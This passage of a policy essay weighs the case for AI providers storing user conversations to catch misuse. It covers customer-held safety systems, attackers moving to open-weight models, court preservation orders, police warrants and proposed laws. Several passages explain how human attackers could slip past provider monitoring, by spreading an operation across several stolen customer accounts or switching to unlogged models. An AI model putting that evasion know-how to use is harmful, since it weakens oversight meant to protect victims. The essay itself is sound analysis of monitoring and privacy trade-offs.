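Both systems leave most of the investigation to the customer. That makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using its API key, as in the ShinyHunters case, the customer's staff are well placed to recognise which requests are not theirs. They can also deal with a dishonest employee or a badly behaved agent. Some customers hold legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports that outsiders may not be allowed to read, but their own reviewers are already cleared to read them.

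The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the culprit. An alert warns the suspect, who could learn from a series of them which requests to avoid. A front company running a hacking operation has no reason to report itself or share the evidence. PSP reduces this problem because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. Anthropic's announcement describes EFS flags going to the customer but does not specify what Anthropic receives, though its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. Vetting customers before they get either system should exclude some culprits, but it will not stop a business from turning dishonest later.

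Separate storage could also hide an attack that runs through several customers. Suppose a gang steals access keys from three customers and uses each for part of the same operation. The conversations are stored in three places under three sets of encryption keys, and software examining one customer's records may detect only a third of the attack. Both providers want to detect misuse across accounts, but their announcements do not explain whether the software can compare different customers' accounts. If it cannot, the provider will have to connect the cases through metadata and safety signals.

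A company could still write a threat report from signals alone, but it would contain little detail. The signals would add to the metadata only that the software had flagged, say, possible severe hacking. OpenAI could not have learned of the immigration ruse from such signals, and Anthropic would have struggled to work out which organisations to warn about GTG-1002. Customers could fill in the details by sharing content, but innocent customers would be much more likely to do so than guilty ones.

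Threat reports would continue, because PSP and EFS do not cover consumer accounts and many business customers will keep ordinary logging. AI companies would mainly lose knowledge of misuse by approved business customers, for which there is already little public evidence.

More capable software might recover some of that knowledge. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system might summarize an operation for investigators who never see the conversations. But a summary detailed enough to identify victims and explain an attacker's methods would reveal much of what the customer wanted to keep private, so someone would still have to decide how much of it the provider may read.

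## Whether the case extends to logging everyone

Even if companies catch some misuse through stored conversations that they couldn't catch by less intrusive means, the argument's fourth premise must also hold. The harm prevented must outweigh the harm of keeping everyone else's conversations, almost all of which come from people nobody suspects of anything.

### Attackers can go elsewhere

Logging a model helps only against people who use that model, and many attackers use several. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* gives examples from OpenAI's October 2025 report. Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian propagandist used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Nimmo told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse"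 of how such people use any one model.

Attackers can also use downloadable "open-weight" models, which no provider logs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose such models, or other providers, to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency pointed to the spread of hacking frameworks, originally built for testing defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers presumably sell access to hosted models, so some of their customers may still show up in a provider's logs.

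The usual reply is that hosted models are stronger, so an attacker who stops using them loses capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short hacking tasks and attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI argues that this gap gives defenders time to prepare.

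An attacker who switches to an open model therefore gets one that is a few months behind, but saves money. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag may also have changed since. AISI would not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

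A few months could matter a great deal if the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones cannot. They matter much less for the attacks the NCSC described, which exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that gave attackers no new capability. The reply therefore supports logging use of the strongest hosted models while they remain ahead of anything people can download, but it is a weak reason to log everyone who uses an older one. Logs of older models would still expose some careless people, such as the Chinese official who edited status reports in ChatGPT, but banning those people would barely hinder them.

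### Courts and police want the logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted its logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, still without an assurance that OpenAI would save this material, she ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

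The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). The order exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, and it could not affect customers with ZDR because OpenAI had stored nothing for them.

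The two sides agreed to end this duty as of 26 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI could resume deleting new chats, except those from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

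The parties also fought over which logs the publishers could examine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the initial demand at 1.4 billion conversations. The plaintiffs later sought 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. When OpenAI proposed to hand over only those that matched a keyword search, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Stein agreed in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court thought privacy was protected well enough by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and limits on how the parties could use the data. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. OpenAI complied, and in March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI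 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Police usually want the conversations of a particular person. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which became public in October 2025. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had told an undercover agent about specific ChatGPT prompts, and the government asked OpenAI for the account behind them. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a harassment suspect's prompts to the chatbot Grok, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*.

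The companies publish counts of government requests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Company and period | For content | For metadata | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
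| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in eighteen months. They are still rare, at about one for every seven million of its more than one billion weekly users. The table omits US national security requests, which the companies report separately and only in broad ranges.

A supporter of logging could fairly count the child abuse warrant as a benefit, and Pfefferkorn agrees that it was properly limited to one user. The greater concern is "reverse" warrants, which are used to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase or visited a particular place. Google received so many for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. Pfefferkorn expects AI companies to face similar demands for the data they keep.

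Defenders of storage can cite the safeguards in Anthropic's 30-day rule, which combines deletion with a record of every time staff open a conversation. Deletion helps because no court can recover a chat that is already gone, but Wang's order applied to chats that OpenAI was about to delete. US agencies can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek legal authority to see it. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Access records may deter curious employees, but they don't limit what a valid warrant can obtain. Encryption limits what a provider can hand over only if somebody else holds the key, as the customer can under Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). An investigator would then have to go to the customer.

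### Lawful questions that people may not ask

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that without privacy protections people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. Its examples include asking how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest and leave an abusive partner.

This is plausible, but EFF offers no measurements, and there is little direct evidence either way. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and has since passed a billion, so the publicity around the preservation order evidently did not drive people away in large numbers. User counts don't show which questions people kept to themselves, however. The clearest reaction to logging came from businesses that declined to use Claude Fable 5, but they had contracts and regulators to consider. A provider could test the effect on individuals by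 offering a random group of users an unlogged mode and later asking them in an anonymous survey what they used it for.

Logging poses a risk to dissidents regardless of how many people change their behaviour. OpenAI uncovered the Chinese campaign against government critics by reading what one official typed into ChatGPT. If one of those critics had used ChatGPT to plan a protest or contact a journalist, OpenAI would have had a record of that conversation too. Pfefferkorn asks whether the company would fight a warrant targeting prompts about protest, abortion or immigration status, particularly given its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration.

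The companies' best answer is that they look for serious misuse and restrict who can read what they find. Dissidents can also benefit when a company exposes their persecutors. But a company can change its own rules, and a government may define serious misuse more broadly than the company does. A dissident could instead run an open-weight model at home, though the model would be weaker and running it would take some technical work. The persecutors in OpenAI's case had a large staff who could do such work.

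### Businesses get more privacy than consumers

The systems that would spare people this choice are for approved organisations. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and ZDR never did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's June retention rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its strongest models. Yet most of the people who talk to chatbots about their health, money and relationships are consumers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that people's AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have. By that standard, consumers have the weakest protection even though they have the most to lose. For example, the preservation order required OpenAI to keep consumers' deleted chats but exempted its Enterprise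 customers.

Vetting is the usual justification for the difference. A provider can check that a company exists, what it does and who will answer for it, and it can write duties into a contract. Anthropic states on its EFS application form that completing the form does not guarantee access. A company also has security staff who can investigate an alert, whereas an alert sent to a lone consumer would often go to the suspect. OpenAI requires PSP customers with ZDR to set up storage that they control, which few individuals could do.

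These are good reasons for not giving consumers EFS as it stands. They are weaker reasons for letting staff read consumers' chats, because OpenAI also receives a signal under PSP and could act on a signal from a consumer account in the same way. Vetted customers are not always safe either, as the thefts of API keys showed. Some differences also depend on the type of contract. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from human review of certain abuse logs, while its staff may read flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms. The type of contract may be a rough guide to how well Google knows a customer, but it is weak evidence of whether that customer's users are dangerous.

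### Rules between full logging and none

Requiring retention only for the most capable models, as Anthropic does, fits the evidence on displacement best, because attackers have no equal substitute for those models. But a model that leads today may have a downloadable equivalent within a year, which would remove most of the reason for logging it. The requirement should therefore have an end date for each model, or at least be reviewed when an open-weight model matches it. Anthropic has so far added new models to its list without announcing when older ones will come off.

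A provider could also keep a conversation only after a classifier flags it. If the classifier wrongly flagged one innocent request in a thousand, the provider would store only that one instead of all thousand. But if errors fall at random, 63% of people who make a thousand innocent requests a year would have at least one on file by the end of the year. The rule would also miss attacks like GTG-1002's, made up of steps that look harmless. Flagging suits dangers that a classifier can recognise from a single request, such as a detailed question about making a pathogen more deadly.

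Providers could also offer ZDR to individuals who prove their identity. This would make it harder for banned users to return under new names, and it would bring the vetting of consumers closer to that of businesses. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy introduced biometric identity checks for consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, but those accounts remain ineligible for ZDR. Requiring proof of identity would suit dissidents and whistleblowers badly, since they may care more about hiding their names than their conversations. It also might not stop professional spies, who can often get convincing false papers.

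Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests the more ambitious approach of putting the checks inside confidential hardware. The hardware could require every request to pass through safety filters and access controls, so nobody would need to read users' chats. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services on confidential hardware, which is evidence against the idea that only large businesses can have this kind of privacy. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. The largest models also need many chips working together, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software without learning the company's secrets.

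Altman himself proposes a legal protection for conversations with AI, similar to the privilege that covers what people tell a doctor or lawyer. As exceptions, automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and threats to life or of a massive cyberattack could go to human reviewers. Privilege would limit access by courts and police more directly than any technical measure, but it would not stop the company from keeping and reading chats. OpenAI also stood to gain from the proposal, because when Altman wrote in September 2025, the company was resisting demands for its logs in the copyright case. Lawmakers could reduce that conflict of interest by letting users, not the provider, decide when to claim the privilege.

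### What a law could require

So far the companies have chosen their own retention rules, but governments could impose some. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two American models for doing so.

The first is mandatory reporting. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. Courts have accepted this because the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts the government and not private companies. A similar duty for AI misuse would let a central body warn other developers when a banned user was likely to move on to their models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours. But a company that has to report only what it finds may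 decide to look less, and could even move to systems where it cannot look, such as models that run on the user's device.

Mandatory record-keeping would close that gap. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and the government still needed legal process to see the records.

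De Mello Barreto doubts that the comparison with bank records fully applies to AI, because conversations reveal far more. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people can keep a privacy interest in phone location data even though a phone company holds it. The Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered and whether people could avoid generating them. AI chats are very revealing and increasingly broad in coverage. The third factor supports a privacy interest less strongly because people choose what to type, though that may change as AI becomes part of ordinary software. A law requiring providers to log everyone could therefore be open to constitutional challenge, even if a company may lawfully do so voluntarily.

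The commentary sketches a narrower law, under which automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Providers could not pass unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use the data to pursue lesser offences they happened to discover. An independent board would check that the monitoring did not expand, and people could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.
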